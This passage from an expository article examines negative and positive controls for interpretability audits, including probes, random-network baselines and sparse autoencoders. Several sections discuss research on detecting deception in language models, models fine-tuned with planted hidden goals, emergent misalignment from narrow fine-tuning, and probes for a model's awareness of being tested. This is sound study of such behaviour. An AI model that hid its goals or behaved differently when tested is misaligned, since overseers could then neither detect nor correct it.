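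Nyoma warns that the probe may have achieved these scores by recognising the prompts, which would make them weaker evidence of a general representation of deception than they appear. Every lie followed an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. A probe that detected the invitation would also score 1.000, whatever the subject.

The results from other layers are consistent with this explanation, since the AUC was at least 0.965 at every layer. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) deliberately used wording that gave the labels away, and its probe scored 1.00 at every layer. Another experiment in *Rift* is better evidence of a common signal. When Nyoma changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, the mean AUC was 0.821. But none of these experiments is a cross-domain control, because they all probe for deception, the property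 whose representation is in question.

A transfer test can also fail when both domains contain the property. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think, distinguish valid statistics from impossible ones. The impossible statistics included confidence intervals that were far too narrow in claims about venture capital, and correlations that were too high in claims about public health. When the models read each claim on its own, a probe trained on public health and applied to venture capital had an AUC of 0.00.

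This score is as far from chance as a perfect score. The probe's direction completely separated the impossible claims from the valid ones, but with the signs reversed. A new probe trained on the venture-capital claims would almost certainly have succeeded. An auditor would have been wrong to conclude from the failed transfer that the model did not represent the validity of those statistics.

### Planted signals and random labels

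Researchers can also create a known answer by planting a signal, and what the result shows depends on where they plant it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) planted one in the data that enters the last step of an analysis. The study investigates why fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) on narrow bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. One explanation predicts a flat direction, along which the model's weights can move with very little effect on its predictions.

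To look for one, Nadaf moved the weights a distance ε along a direction and measured the change L in the predictions. For small distances,

L ≈ c · ε^β

where c is a constant. An ordinary direction has an exponent β of 2, so doubling the distance multiplies the change by 4. A flat direction has a larger exponent. If β is 4, the change starts out much smaller, and doubling the distance multiplies it by 16. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope β, which Nadaf estimated from five distances.

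The directions related to the bad-advice models had an exponent of 2.001. To find out whether the fitting code could return anything else, Nadaf gave it artificial curves with exponents of 2 and 4, and it returned 2.00 and 4.00. But this test did not use the model, so the code would have passed even if the part of the program that moves the weights had been broken.

Nadaf acknowledges this limit and tested the rest of the procedure on random directions in the same model, which were not expected to be flat. The result was 2.002, within the passing range of 1.6 to 2.4 set before the run. This test is closer to a negative control in the sense used here, because it runs the whole procedure on the audited model. There was no positive control, because no direction in the model was known to be flat.

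Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted their signals in the models themselves. They trained versions of Mistral and Qwen to pursue odd goals: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending the epicycles of Ptolemy's astronomy and advocating the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their method uses features learned from several other models to describe a new model, then looks for new features in what this description leaves out.

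The method ranked a feature for the planted goal first in all six runs, three on each model. Wu and Che retrained two rival methods only on Mistral, where those methods ranked their best matching feature 12th and 9th on average. This experiment tests the whole process from the model to the verdict, unlike Nadaf's artificial curves.

Wu and Che's experiment is a different test from a cross-domain control. The additional training changes the model, and the planted goals were unusually easy to see because they appeared in every answer to the audit prompts before any intervention. Wu and Che describe the experiment as a synthetic benchmark, not an audit of a goal that arose naturally.

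They also used different pipelines for the planted goals and for a real question, how Qwen frames politics. They trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on transcripts in which the planted goals appeared, but for politics they trained one of 8,192 features on neutral web text. Success with the planted goals therefore does not show that the politics pipeline would have found a goal of the same kind.

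Selectivity is based on random labels, which differ from both kinds of planted signal because using them keeps the audit's texts and only makes the labels meaningless. A cross-domain control changes both the texts and the labels, but its labels still mean something, so it can test whether a pipeline finds real structure.

### Borderline cases

Pradhan and Goley also used a control based on another property of the same texts. They placed the claims in a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed, and probed the hidden state of the last token before the model's reply. A probe for whether a source's methodology was legitimate had AUCs of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo when they applied it across subjects. A probe for whether its statistics were possible had AUCs of only 0.52 and 0.56.

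The methodology probe is a positive control for the second result. There was independent reason to expect it to succeed, because the models gave far more weight to sources with a plausible methodology and so must have distinguished those sources from others somehow. Both probes read the same conversations at the same token, so the contrast between their results makes it unlikely that the researchers extracted the wrong hidden states.

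But nonsensical methodology changes much of a source's vocabulary, while impossible statistics may change only a few digits. A pipeline that detects the first may not be sensitive enough to detect the second. Pradhan and Goley also highlight layer 8 because the methodology probe transferred best there. This choice favours the control, although the statistics probe stayed near chance at every other layer too. Their comparison is not a cross-domain control under the definition, because the texts are the same. It is better than a cross-domain control at exposing errors in how the pipeline handles those texts, so an auditor has good reason to run both.

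A control that tests the same property in different texts is harder to classify. When the models read each claim without the surrounding conversation, probes for impossible statistics separated the claims with mean scores of 0.87 and 0.88, counting reversed rankings as successes, so the pipeline can detect even a difference of a few digits in these models. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the conversation suppresses the signal. The probe results alone cannot establish this, because the information might remain at the claim's tokens without reaching the last token.

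Suppose the auditor of the loan letters wanted to use French letters as her control. She would already need to know that the model represents class in French, and she could hardly learn that from an audit like the one she is checking. If the French letters were full of obvious clues and the model could name each writer's class when asked, she would have an independent answer, but English letters with obvious clues would give her one too. So changing the language is not enough to make a control. *Rift* reports that a probe trained on English lies had an AUC of 1.000 in four other languages, but this is again a transfer test.

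Testing a different model with a known answer can be a useful check, but it doesn't meet the condition that the model be the same. Before any fine-tuning, Nadaf ran a published model that was known to be misaligned through the procedure for judging answers. The study would have stopped if fewer than 15 percent of the model's answers had counted as misaligned. The model met that threshold, and a later rescoring put the figure at 27.9 percent. *CleanScore* (2026), which tests whether models have already seen benchmark questions, created its own positive cases by training models on 100 of the audited questions. It left out another 100 for comparison and ran the same audit again. Neither check involves probes, but an auditor could check a probe in the same way, using a model trained to represent a property.

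Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested their search on a small model with very few connections, in which earlier researchers had traced by hand four neurons that help close quotation marks. The search found two of them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando explain that one of the missed neurons responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it could not distinguish their categories, and that the other acts on a quantity they did not measure. Both explanations are plausible, but they were made after the result was known, and without a pass mark it is unclear whether two out of four is a success. The model's sparse connections also make its neurons unusually easy to interpret, so the search could do well there and still miss features in an ordinary language model.

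## Controls that should fail: unrelated properties and untrained networks

Suppose the auditor's class probe had scored an AUC of 0.80 instead of 0.52. Before reporting that the model represents social class, she could run the same pipeline on 300 cookery recipes to predict whether each recipe's author was born on an odd or even date, with half the recipes in each group. The recipes do not mention birthdays, so the AUC should fall between about 0.41 and 0.59. If it were 0.78, the pipeline would be producing high scores without any signal, and her 0.80 would not be evidence that the model represents class.

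She could also keep the letters and replace the model with a copy that has the same architecture but random weights, and so has learned nothing about social class or anything else.

A finding supports a claim only if the pipeline would have been less likely to produce it if the claim were false. The recipes contain no information about the label, so a high score on them casts doubt on everything the pipeline reports. The random copy still receives the letters, which contain clues to the label such as boarding schools and dockside jobs, so a high score there casts doubt only on the claim that training was responsible.

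### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

An unrelated property can serve as a control even if the hidden states contain it, provided that the audit claims more than that a probe can decode something. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether a model's score on a syntax probe predicts how well the model judges grammar. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. One of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix B that makes the squared distance between two words match the number of steps d between them in the sentence's grammatical tree:

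‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ d(i, j)

In "The dogs near the door bark", "dogs" and "bark" are one step apart in the syntax tree, although there are three words between them. The probe's distances are used to build a predicted tree, and the probe's score is the share of the true links that this tree contains.

Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical judgement with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. If the probes detect knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should get more pairs right.

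Scores on the structural probe showed little relation to scores on BLiMP. An increase of ten points on the probe was associated with an increase of 1.3 points on BLiMP, a slope that was not statistically significant (p = 0.117). A variant of the structural probe gave almost the same result, and a probe for each word's grammatical head had a slope of zero. A further analysis checked, for each difficult pair, whether the structural probe had found the link that mattered, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four test sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60 percent of cases for most models, about the rate expected by chance.

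Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing does not predict performance on such tests at all, which is a little too strong. The 95 percent interval calculated from the p-value runs from a loss of about 0.3 BLiMP points to a gain of about 3 for ten extra probe points. Most of the models also did well on BLiMP, so there was little variation for any probe to predict.

Of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement ("The girl saw herself" against "The girl saw himself") correlated significantly with a syntax probe. The structural probe's score explained about 27 percent of the variation between models, and the result remained significant after correction for testing 13 phenomena.

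Such a correlation needs a control, because better models may have both richer hidden states and better grammar, in which case almost any probe's score would rise with performance on BLiMP. The researchers therefore trained a control probe to predict the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that gives each word the same vector in every context. They used only pairs of words with the same part of speech, so that the probe could not succeed by telling nouns from verbs. To check that the probe ignored context, they put each of 500 words into ten different sentences. A word's hidden states varied from sentence to sentence, but the probe's projection removed almost all of this variation.

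The control comes from another domain in that it concerns word meaning instead of syntax, but it is not a full cross-domain control because it uses the same sentences as the syntax probes. It is also an unusual negative control, because the probe is meant to find word meaning in the hidden states but should fail to predict grammatical performance.

The control score correlated significantly with accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular forms, as in "She broke the cup" against "She broken the cup". Agarwal and colleagues treat this correlation as spurious and infer that the structural probe's correlation with anaphor agreement is probably spurious too. The control result justifies caution about any single correlation, but the control score does not account for the one with anaphor agreement. When they added it to that regression, the structural probe's slope hardly changed (from 0.165 to 0.168)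 and remained significant. The control may also not be as unrelated to irregular forms as it looks, because a model has to learn these forms word by word and the control probe tests for information about individual words.

### The dead salmon

Brain imaging has a famous example of a control that should have failed. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found activity in its brain that was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 inactive regions each have a one in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about ten will look active.

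*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar cases from research on neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to the output, can look just as plausible after researchers randomise the network's weights. Methods that search for circuits (small sub-networks that carry out a task) can also find them in random networks, and methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm can find matches there too.

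The paper turns its comparison of BERT with random copies into a test for any method with a numerical score. If T is the trained network's score and B is the number of random copies, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks reaches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With fewer than 19 random networks, the p-value cannot be as low as 0.05. The score could be a probe's held-out accuracy, or how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour.

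Probes for parts of speech in BERT beat the random networks only in the middle layers, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always predicts the most common tag. The result for sentiment in film reviews was less encouraging, because the probes did not beat the random networks in any layer.

The choice of weights to randomise affects what the test can show. In another experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained model's word vectors but had random weights in all the layers above. The word vectors alone predicted location better than guessing, and by the last layers, probes of the trained model were clearly more accurate than probes of the copies. This comparison measures what the layers above the word vectors learned, but not how much geography the word vectors gained from training, because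 the copies have the same vectors.

The paper calls this kind of test "a very low bar". It argues that many interpretability questions have a deeper problem, because several incompatible explanations fit the same data equally well. If a network has two parallel pathways and either one is enough to produce a behaviour, a search for the responsible circuit may return either or both. The paper therefore asks researchers to state which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors, and then to report their uncertainty about the answer. The paper presents this proposal as tentative, and it is more a research programme than a procedure, whereas an auditor could already run the comparison with random networks.

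The dead salmon is a slightly misleading analogy for a random network. The salmon's brain could not process the photographs, so any match between its activity and the task had to be a coincidence. A random network's hidden states, however, do depend on the text it is given.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used controls that separate these two situations. They studied sparse autoencoders, the networks that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando used to break hidden states into features. Researchers often score such features automatically. A language model describes a feature from texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. Accurate predictions give a high score.

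The researchers trained autoencoders on the hidden states of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained word vectors. They also ran the trained model on noise, replacing every word vector with new random numbers each time the word occurred, so the hidden states had no stable relation to the text.

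The researchers scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise version were close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. Repeating the experiment on two of the models, with autoencoders trained on ten times as much text, gave similar results. The noise version shows that the score can come out low. The score distinguishes a network that receives text from one that receives noise, but in large models it often fails to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

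Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained models the spread grew with depth. One feature from layer 12 of an untrained network responded to the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical training equipment and running shoes. A one-word description is enough to predict where such a feature is active, so the feature can score well even though it doesn't distinguish the word's meanings. The trained model also had features that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions, but these can't be seen in an average over 100 features. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against using the average score as a test of learning than against sparse autoencoders.

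Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the space of hidden states. In two versions, they froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, they trained the decoder's directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.

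In the main comparison, the restricted autoencoders appeared almost as good as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 for automatic interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature was used to identify a concept such as sentiment. In a test of editing facts by changing features, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

The third version accounts for much of this, and it is not very random. Hidden states in Gemma-2-2B, the main model in the study, have 2,304 entries, and two random directions of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a direction it learns from the data (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which leaves a lot of room for learning. With the decoder completely frozen, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62, against roughly 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary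 autoencoder. The single-feature test is more worrying, because at one setting the completely frozen decoder matched the ordinary one at 0.70. The autoencoders for this model have 73,728 features, so some are likely to line up with a concept even if their directions are never trained.

A test on artificial data gives stronger evidence against relying on the usual scores. Korznikov and colleagues generated hidden states from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four autoencoder designs they tried reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 percent. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct its input well while missing most of the features that generated it.

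### Geometric constraints in CAD sketches

An untrained network is most informative as a control when an audit tests it for more than one property, because training may have contributed to some properties and not others. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (Liang, Cheng and Wajid, 2026) probed eight language models for geometric constraints in computer-aided design (CAD) sketches. The models received each sketch as text listing its lines, circles and other shapes with their coordinates, but not the constraints.

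The researchers probed for two properties. The local one is the relation between two shapes, which has eight possible labels, such as parallel, tangent or unconstrained. The global one is whether the whole sketch has too few constraints to fix its shape, just enough, or too many. The researchers reported macro-F1, which combines a probe's missed cases and false alarms for each label and averages over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

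| Method | Local relations | Global status |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the raw numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Boosted decision trees on the raw numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, random networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
| Linear probe, trained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |
| Gain from training | 0.174–0.220 | 0.041–0.051 |

Random networks, which have learned nothing, scored nearly as high on global status as the trained models, so a score above 0.7 is not good evidence that training taught the models when a sketch is fully determined. Training made much more difference to local relations, although random networks scored well above chance there too. A control with random labels could not have revealed how much training contributed. On local relations, the trained models' selectivity was between 0.558 and 0.597, which shows that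 the probes were not just memorising but doesn't show where the information came from.

Liang and colleagues summarise the contrast in a dissociation index, the gain from training on local relations minus the gain on global status. The index was 0.220 − 0.051 = 0.169 for Qwen2.5-3B and ranged from 0.128 to 0.169 across the eight models. Every 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero.

The index is less conclusive than those intervals suggest. Each model had only one random counterpart, so the test from *The Dead Salmons* could not give a p-value below 1/2 for any single model. The evidence is stronger across all eight models together, because every trained model beat its counterpart on both properties. If training made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 for each property. However, the comparisons share the same sketches, so they are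 not fully independent. The researchers also read both properties at the layer where the trained model did best on local relations, which biases the index towards a positive value.

Another possible explanation is that errors in the labels limit how high a probe can score. The labels for global status come from a simple count of how many ways the sketch can still move, and this count can be wrong when some constraints are redundant. If these errors keep even a perfect probe from scoring far above 0.74, training could add little to the 0.68 that random networks already scored. A lower index for global status would then reflect a smaller rise in the score, which would not establish that the models learned less about it.

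Part of the gain on local relations depends on the order in which the text lists the shapes. When the researchers shuffled that order, the trained models' scores fell by 0.107 to 0.129 but were still 0.059 to 0.100 above those of random networks given the original order. So training made the relations easier to decode even without the clue from the order, but by less than the table suggests.

Liang and colleagues then asked the models to choose among the eight local relations for 2,000 pairs of shapes. The models' answers had a macro-F1 of 0.028 to 0.344, while probes on the same pairs scored 0.683 to 0.725. The gap ranged from 0.381 in Qwen3.5-9B to 0.686 in Mistral-7B, which answered "Coincident" for 99.8 percent of the pairs. Correcting for each model's preference for certain labels still left gaps of 0.345 to 0.562.

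This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models were given no examples. After fine-tuning on 400 pairs, three of the models reached a macro-F1 of 0.637 to 0.699. But fine-tuning may have taught them something new about geometry, so the improvement does not show that they already had the answer and could not express it.

The researchers also tried to change the models' answers from "no constraint" to "parallel" by pushing the hidden states in the direction that separates the two classes. Even the strongest push produced the intended answer in at most 7 percent of cases, while random directions, the negative control, did so in up to 8.2 percent. The gain over random networks is therefore evidence that training made local relations easier to decode, but not that the models use them when they answer.

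### Information that random networks preserve

A probe that succeeds on a random network may not have made a mistake. Random weights rarely map two different texts to the same hidden state, so most of the information in the text survives. Random layers can even make a property easier for a linear probe to find. In the CAD study, a linear classifier scored 0.384 for global status on the raw numbers, while linear probes on random networks scored at least 0.676. Liang and colleagues suggest that the random layers combine the numbers in ways that a linear probe can use. Heap and colleagues similarly found that passing word vectors through a small random network made the vectors easier to describe with a few features. They concede that an autoencoder trained on a random network might be accurately describing the network's simple computation.

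The objection is right that if a probe finds sentiment in a random network on held-out reviews, sentiment is decodable there. The result is not a false discovery like the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon fMRI study. The control removes the high score as evidence that training put the property in the hidden states, but it does not prove that training didn't. A trained model might discard most of a review's wording and keep a summary of its sentiment, while a random network keeps traces of all the words, and a probe could score equally well on both.

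Success on a random network also doesn't show that the trained model ignores the property, because a model can use information that passes through from its input. If the class probe scored 0.80 on both the bank's model and a random copy, the auditor could report that the letters reveal class and that the hidden states preserve it, but not that training had given the model a representation of class. The bank might not care about the difference, since it is worried that class will influence the assessments. The auditor would have to test that by intervening.

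A control that every sound pipeline should fail needs inputs that don't contain the information being probed for. The recipes meet this condition because they contain no information about birthdays, and Heap and colleagues met it by using noise. If a probe of a random network that reads the recipes scored high on birthdays, the result would be an error by any standard.

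## Choosing a control that should succeed

Because the class probe's AUC was 0.52, the auditor needs a task on which her pipeline should succeed. If she chooses badly, a sound pipeline could fail the control, or a faulty one could pass it. A good control meets four requirements, each of which guards against a particular mistake.

| Requirement | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| The auditor knows the answer from a source other than the pipeline | Control and pipeline agree only because they share the same errors |
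| Text length, format, token position, class balance and sample size match the audit | The pipeline passes because the control was easier, or fails because it was harder |
| No surface cue, such as length, layout or a stock phrase, solves the task | The probe passes by reading the cue |
| The auditor fixes the control and the pass mark before the run | She changes one or the other until the pipeline passes |

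The control's signal should also be about as faint as the one she is looking for, which is a matter of statistical power.

### An answer from another source

A study of medical images shows what happens when a control's expected result is less certain than it looks. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) investigated which visual features neural networks use to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. They built an image generator with seven settings, one for each feature that doctors look for, such as blood vessels or irregular pigmentation. To audit a network, they raised one setting from 0 to 1, held the others fixed, and measured how much the network's output changed.

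To test whether the audit identifies the right feature, the researchers trained more networks, each to detect a single feature. One control was for blue-whitish veil, a bluish haze over a lesion. A separate model had scored every image for each feature, and the researchers trained the control to distinguish images in the top quarter of veil scores from those in the bottom quarter. But veil is rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images scored 0.5 or more. As a result, the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil score, compared with 1.22 in blood vessel score.

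In the audit, the settings for vessels and pigmentation each raised this network's output by 4.9 units, while the setting for veil raised it by 1.2. The audit therefore failed under the rule the researchers had fixed in advance. But its result may well have been accurate, because the network's training had done little to encourage learning about veil.

A rival method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) passed the same control. Like a probe, TCAV fits a direction that separates images with a feature from other images. It then checks whether moving along that direction raises the network's output. Its example images came from the same veil scores as the control, so they had the same confounds. Most likely, the control rejected a method that was probably right and accepted one that had the same confounds as the control itself. But the audit could also have failed because the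 veil setting did not reliably change veil more than the other settings did.

Rahman and colleagues then built better controls. They paired images that scored high on a target feature with images that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis. The pairs differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any of the other six. The audit recovered the target in all 16 of these controls, while TCAV recovered it in 11.

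The scores for these pairs still came from the model that had supplied the generator's training labels, so a shared error could have made the audit and the controls agree. The researchers repeated the test with scores from a second model, and the audit recovered the target in all 12 controls they could test. They found only 37 training pairs for a fourth feature, fewer than the minimum of 50 they had set.

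These counts overstate the evidence somewhat. The four networks for each feature learned from the same image pairs, so the 16 controls test only four features and the 12 test only three. Both scoring models had also learned from the same collection of expert labels. When Rahman and colleagues trained 18 networks on shuffled melanoma labels, their pass rule would have accepted four of them as pigmentation controls. The rule only required the target feature to have the largest significant effect, and pigmentation often had the largest effect in networks that had learned nothing about melanoma. The gap between the target and the other features was a better guide, at least for three of the four features.

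### Conditions that match the audit

*Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026), a study of scientific discoveries claimed for AI systems, explains why a control has to run under the audit's conditions. Nothing the researchers had built passed their whole panel of tests. They had taken this as a sign that the panel was strict, but then realised that a panel unable to detect anything would have produced the same results. To find out which was true, they needed something that passed when measured in exactly the same way. They also found that a hand-built method had called an RNA-folding program about 128 times per target, while two language models had called it about 28 and 13 times, so they reran the hand-built method with a limit of 30 calls.

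For probes, the resource most likely to differ between the control and the main comparison is the number of texts. *Excess Separability* uses probes to look for signs that a model has memorised a benchmark. It compares the benchmark with texts the model has not seen, and takes its baseline from a comparison between two sets of unseen texts. In simulations with no real effect, a baseline with half as many texts as the main comparison gave false positives in 21.7 percent of runs, compared with 6.7 percent when the numbers were equal. A second simulator showed no such difference, so unequal samples do not always raise the false positive rate, but making them equal takes little effort.

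Class balance can make a control look harder or easier than it is. Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), in *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, had Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, write 270 introductions to research articles. Each prompt gave the model a British or Chinese persona, who was a student, a postdoc at an English-medium institution or a postdoc at a Chinese-medium one. They averaged the hidden states over each introduction and trained the same kind of probe to predict nationality, medium of instruction and role. They also trained a classifier on the introductions' words and word pairs. All three probes did best at layer 18.

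| Property | Probe accuracy | Probe accuracy, shuffled labels | Text classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 0.968 | 0.499 | 0.371 |
| Medium of instruction | 0.884 | 0.504 | 0.417 |
| Role | 0.940 | 0.575 | 0.676 |

Two of every three personas were postdocs, so a probe that always answered "postdoc" would score 0.667. The text classifier barely improved on that, even though role looks almost as easy as nationality by raw accuracy. Role ranks above medium of instruction by raw accuracy but below it by selectivity (0.365 against 0.380). An auditor who used role as a control for nationality, and set her pass mark as if guessing scored 0.5, would have made the control easier to pass than she thought.

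The prompts stated all three properties explicitly, yet the probe accuracies differed by more than eight points. So an auditor cannot expect every represented property to reach the score of one control.

The study is more useful as a set of positive controls than as evidence about culture. Jackson and colleagues argue that the nationality signal does not come only from prompt wording, because the probe far outperformed the text classifier and usually worked across different groups of prompts. But the text classifier was given only the introductions, while the model was also given the persona in the prompt and could carry the word "British" forward in its hidden states. The test across groups does not rule out this explanation either, because every group used the same six personas.

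The text classifier's score of 0.371 for nationality is also suspicious, since guessing would score 0.5. One possible reason is that each prompt template produced six introductions on one topic, three British and three Chinese. When a British text is in the test set, the training set contains at most two British texts on its topic but up to three Chinese ones, so a classifier that picks up topic words will tend to predict the wrong nationality. Keeping all six texts from a template together, in either the training set or the test set, would have prevented this.

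### Surface cues

Researchers who probe for several kinds of text often take each kind from a different dataset, so anything that distinguishes the datasets also predicts the label. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether the open model Qwen3-14B has separate representations of deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation). They took 250 questions of each type from a different benchmark and probed the last token of each prompt. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy.

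The benchmarks also differed in vocabulary and style, and the abductive questions had two answer options instead of four. Since every deductive question came from the same benchmark, a probe that detected deduction would give the same answers as one that detected the benchmark. Dropping the abductive questions left only questions with four options, and the probe was still nearly perfect, so it did not depend on the number of options.

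To remove the cues, the researchers used the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response to predict each hidden state, then subtracted the prediction. A new probe on the remainder scored about 33.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire original result.

This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Because benchmark and reasoning type coincide, subtracting everything that the benchmark predicts also removes any average difference between the reasoning types. The probe's accuracy would have collapsed even if the model represented deduction. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their subtraction may remove real signal, and suggest subtracting only what the number of options and the response length predict. Still, their experiment does show that the probe's 100 percent accuracy was not evidence of separate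 representations, which is reason enough to reject such a task as a control.

A classifier given only the text can expose some of these cues. *PRISM* (2026) reports such a check on Abdelnabi and Salem's 2025 probe for detecting when Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family, is aware of being tested. The probe was 95.1 percent accurate on sentences from the model's reasoning. A classifier that only counted words in the same sentences reached 96.5 percent, relying mostly on words such as "test" and "hypothetical". It still reached 96.0 percent after the researchers removed duplicates and kept closely related examples from appearing in both the training and test data. The model may still represent being tested, but the probe's accuracy can't show whether it does.

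*They Infer What You Meant* is better designed to keep words from giving away the answer. The study probes for whether people sharing something they have made want recognition or criticism. Its 120 messages come in pairs with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the words before the ending reveal the intent, and each intent has eight wordings. The researcher trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth.

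A classifier that counts words scored 0.48 on the unseen wordings, about chance. The probe on Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. When the wording gave away the labels, the probe already scored 1.00 at layer 6. A perfect score from the earliest layers onwards therefore suggests that a control may be too easy.

Even the careful version may leave some verbal cues. A classifier that counts words treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated, but a language model gives them similar vectors before any further processing. A probe could transfer from one wording to another because the words have similar meanings, even if the model has not inferred what the sender wants. A classifier trained on averaged word vectors would have been a stricter comparison. The rise from 0.74 to 1.00 suggests that the later layers add something, but it does not show how much of the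 early score comes from related words.

Some properties do not allow such a design. The same study tried to distinguish people who want to vent from people who want a solution, and counting words already gave 0.79, because it is hard to ask to vent without using the vocabulary of venting. The requirement that no surface cue solves the task must still allow some evidence in the text, because a model that reads only text has no other way to learn a writer's class. In the loan letters, that evidence is a few words about a school or a father's job. Such words are acceptable in a control if they are about as rare and varied as those in the audit, but a cue present in every text, such as its length or the layout of the website it came from, is not acceptable.

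### The size of the text baseline

Checking for surface cues requires care, because almost any probe looks impressive next to a weak text classifier. *Excess Separability* first tested a simple difference, the probe's accuracy minus that of a classifier trained on a control set of surface features. Any remaining accuracy would count as the model's contribution.

The study ran this comparison on simulated data in which the two groups of texts differed only in surface features, so the test should have reported a finding in about 5 percent of runs.

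| Surface features in the control set | Accuracy of the surface classifier | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.530 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.988 |

Adding features made the surface classifier less accurate, because it had more weights to estimate from the same number of texts. The probe's accuracy did not fall, so the gap between their accuracies grew until nearly every run produced a false finding. An analyst might easily have mistaken the largest control set for the most cautious choice.

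The study's remedy is to compare layers with one another. If A_ℓ is the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ, B is the surface classifier's accuracy, and the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

Σ w_ℓ (A_ℓ − B) = Σ w_ℓ A_ℓ

The test no longer uses the surface classifier, and its false-positive rate stayed at or below 0.025 for all three control sets. But it now measures whether accuracy changes with depth in the expected way, which is a different question. It also needs a correction for surface differences that become easier or harder to read from layer to layer. On real models, allowing for the uncertainty in this correction raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

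Subtraction caused problems here and in the study of reasoning types, which is a reason to match the texts before training the probe. An auditor who still wants a text classifier for comparison should give it few enough features that it can learn from 300 texts, and check that it can detect a cue she knows is there.

### Fixing the choice beforehand

Suppose a faulty pipeline has a 5 percent chance of passing any one control. If the auditor tries 20 independent controls and reports only the best result, the chance of reporting a pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

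*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026), which is not a probing study, openly reports such a search. The researchers tested an audit on Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. A control that combined annoyance with disapproval gave a borderline result, so they scanned other emotions and found that gratitude gave a clear one. They label the gratitude control post hoc. It shows that the expected effect can occur in natural text, but not how often the audit would have found it with an emotion chosen in advance.

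Rahman and colleagues wrote each pass rule into the analysis code before the run that tested it, and reported the rule that failed. They devised the rule for matched controls only after that failure, but before they knew the new controls' results. This is a reasonable way to improve a bad control, as long as the report includes the first attempt. An auditor who replaces a failed control should be able to point to a fault in it that does not depend on the pipeline's score, such as the lack of veil in the veil images.

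### Candidate domains

Several well-studied properties could serve as controls. The table compares them for an audit like the loan letter audit, which averages over whole texts and uses a linear probe to separate two classes.

| Domain | Source of the answer | Main surface cue | Fit with the loan-letter pipeline |
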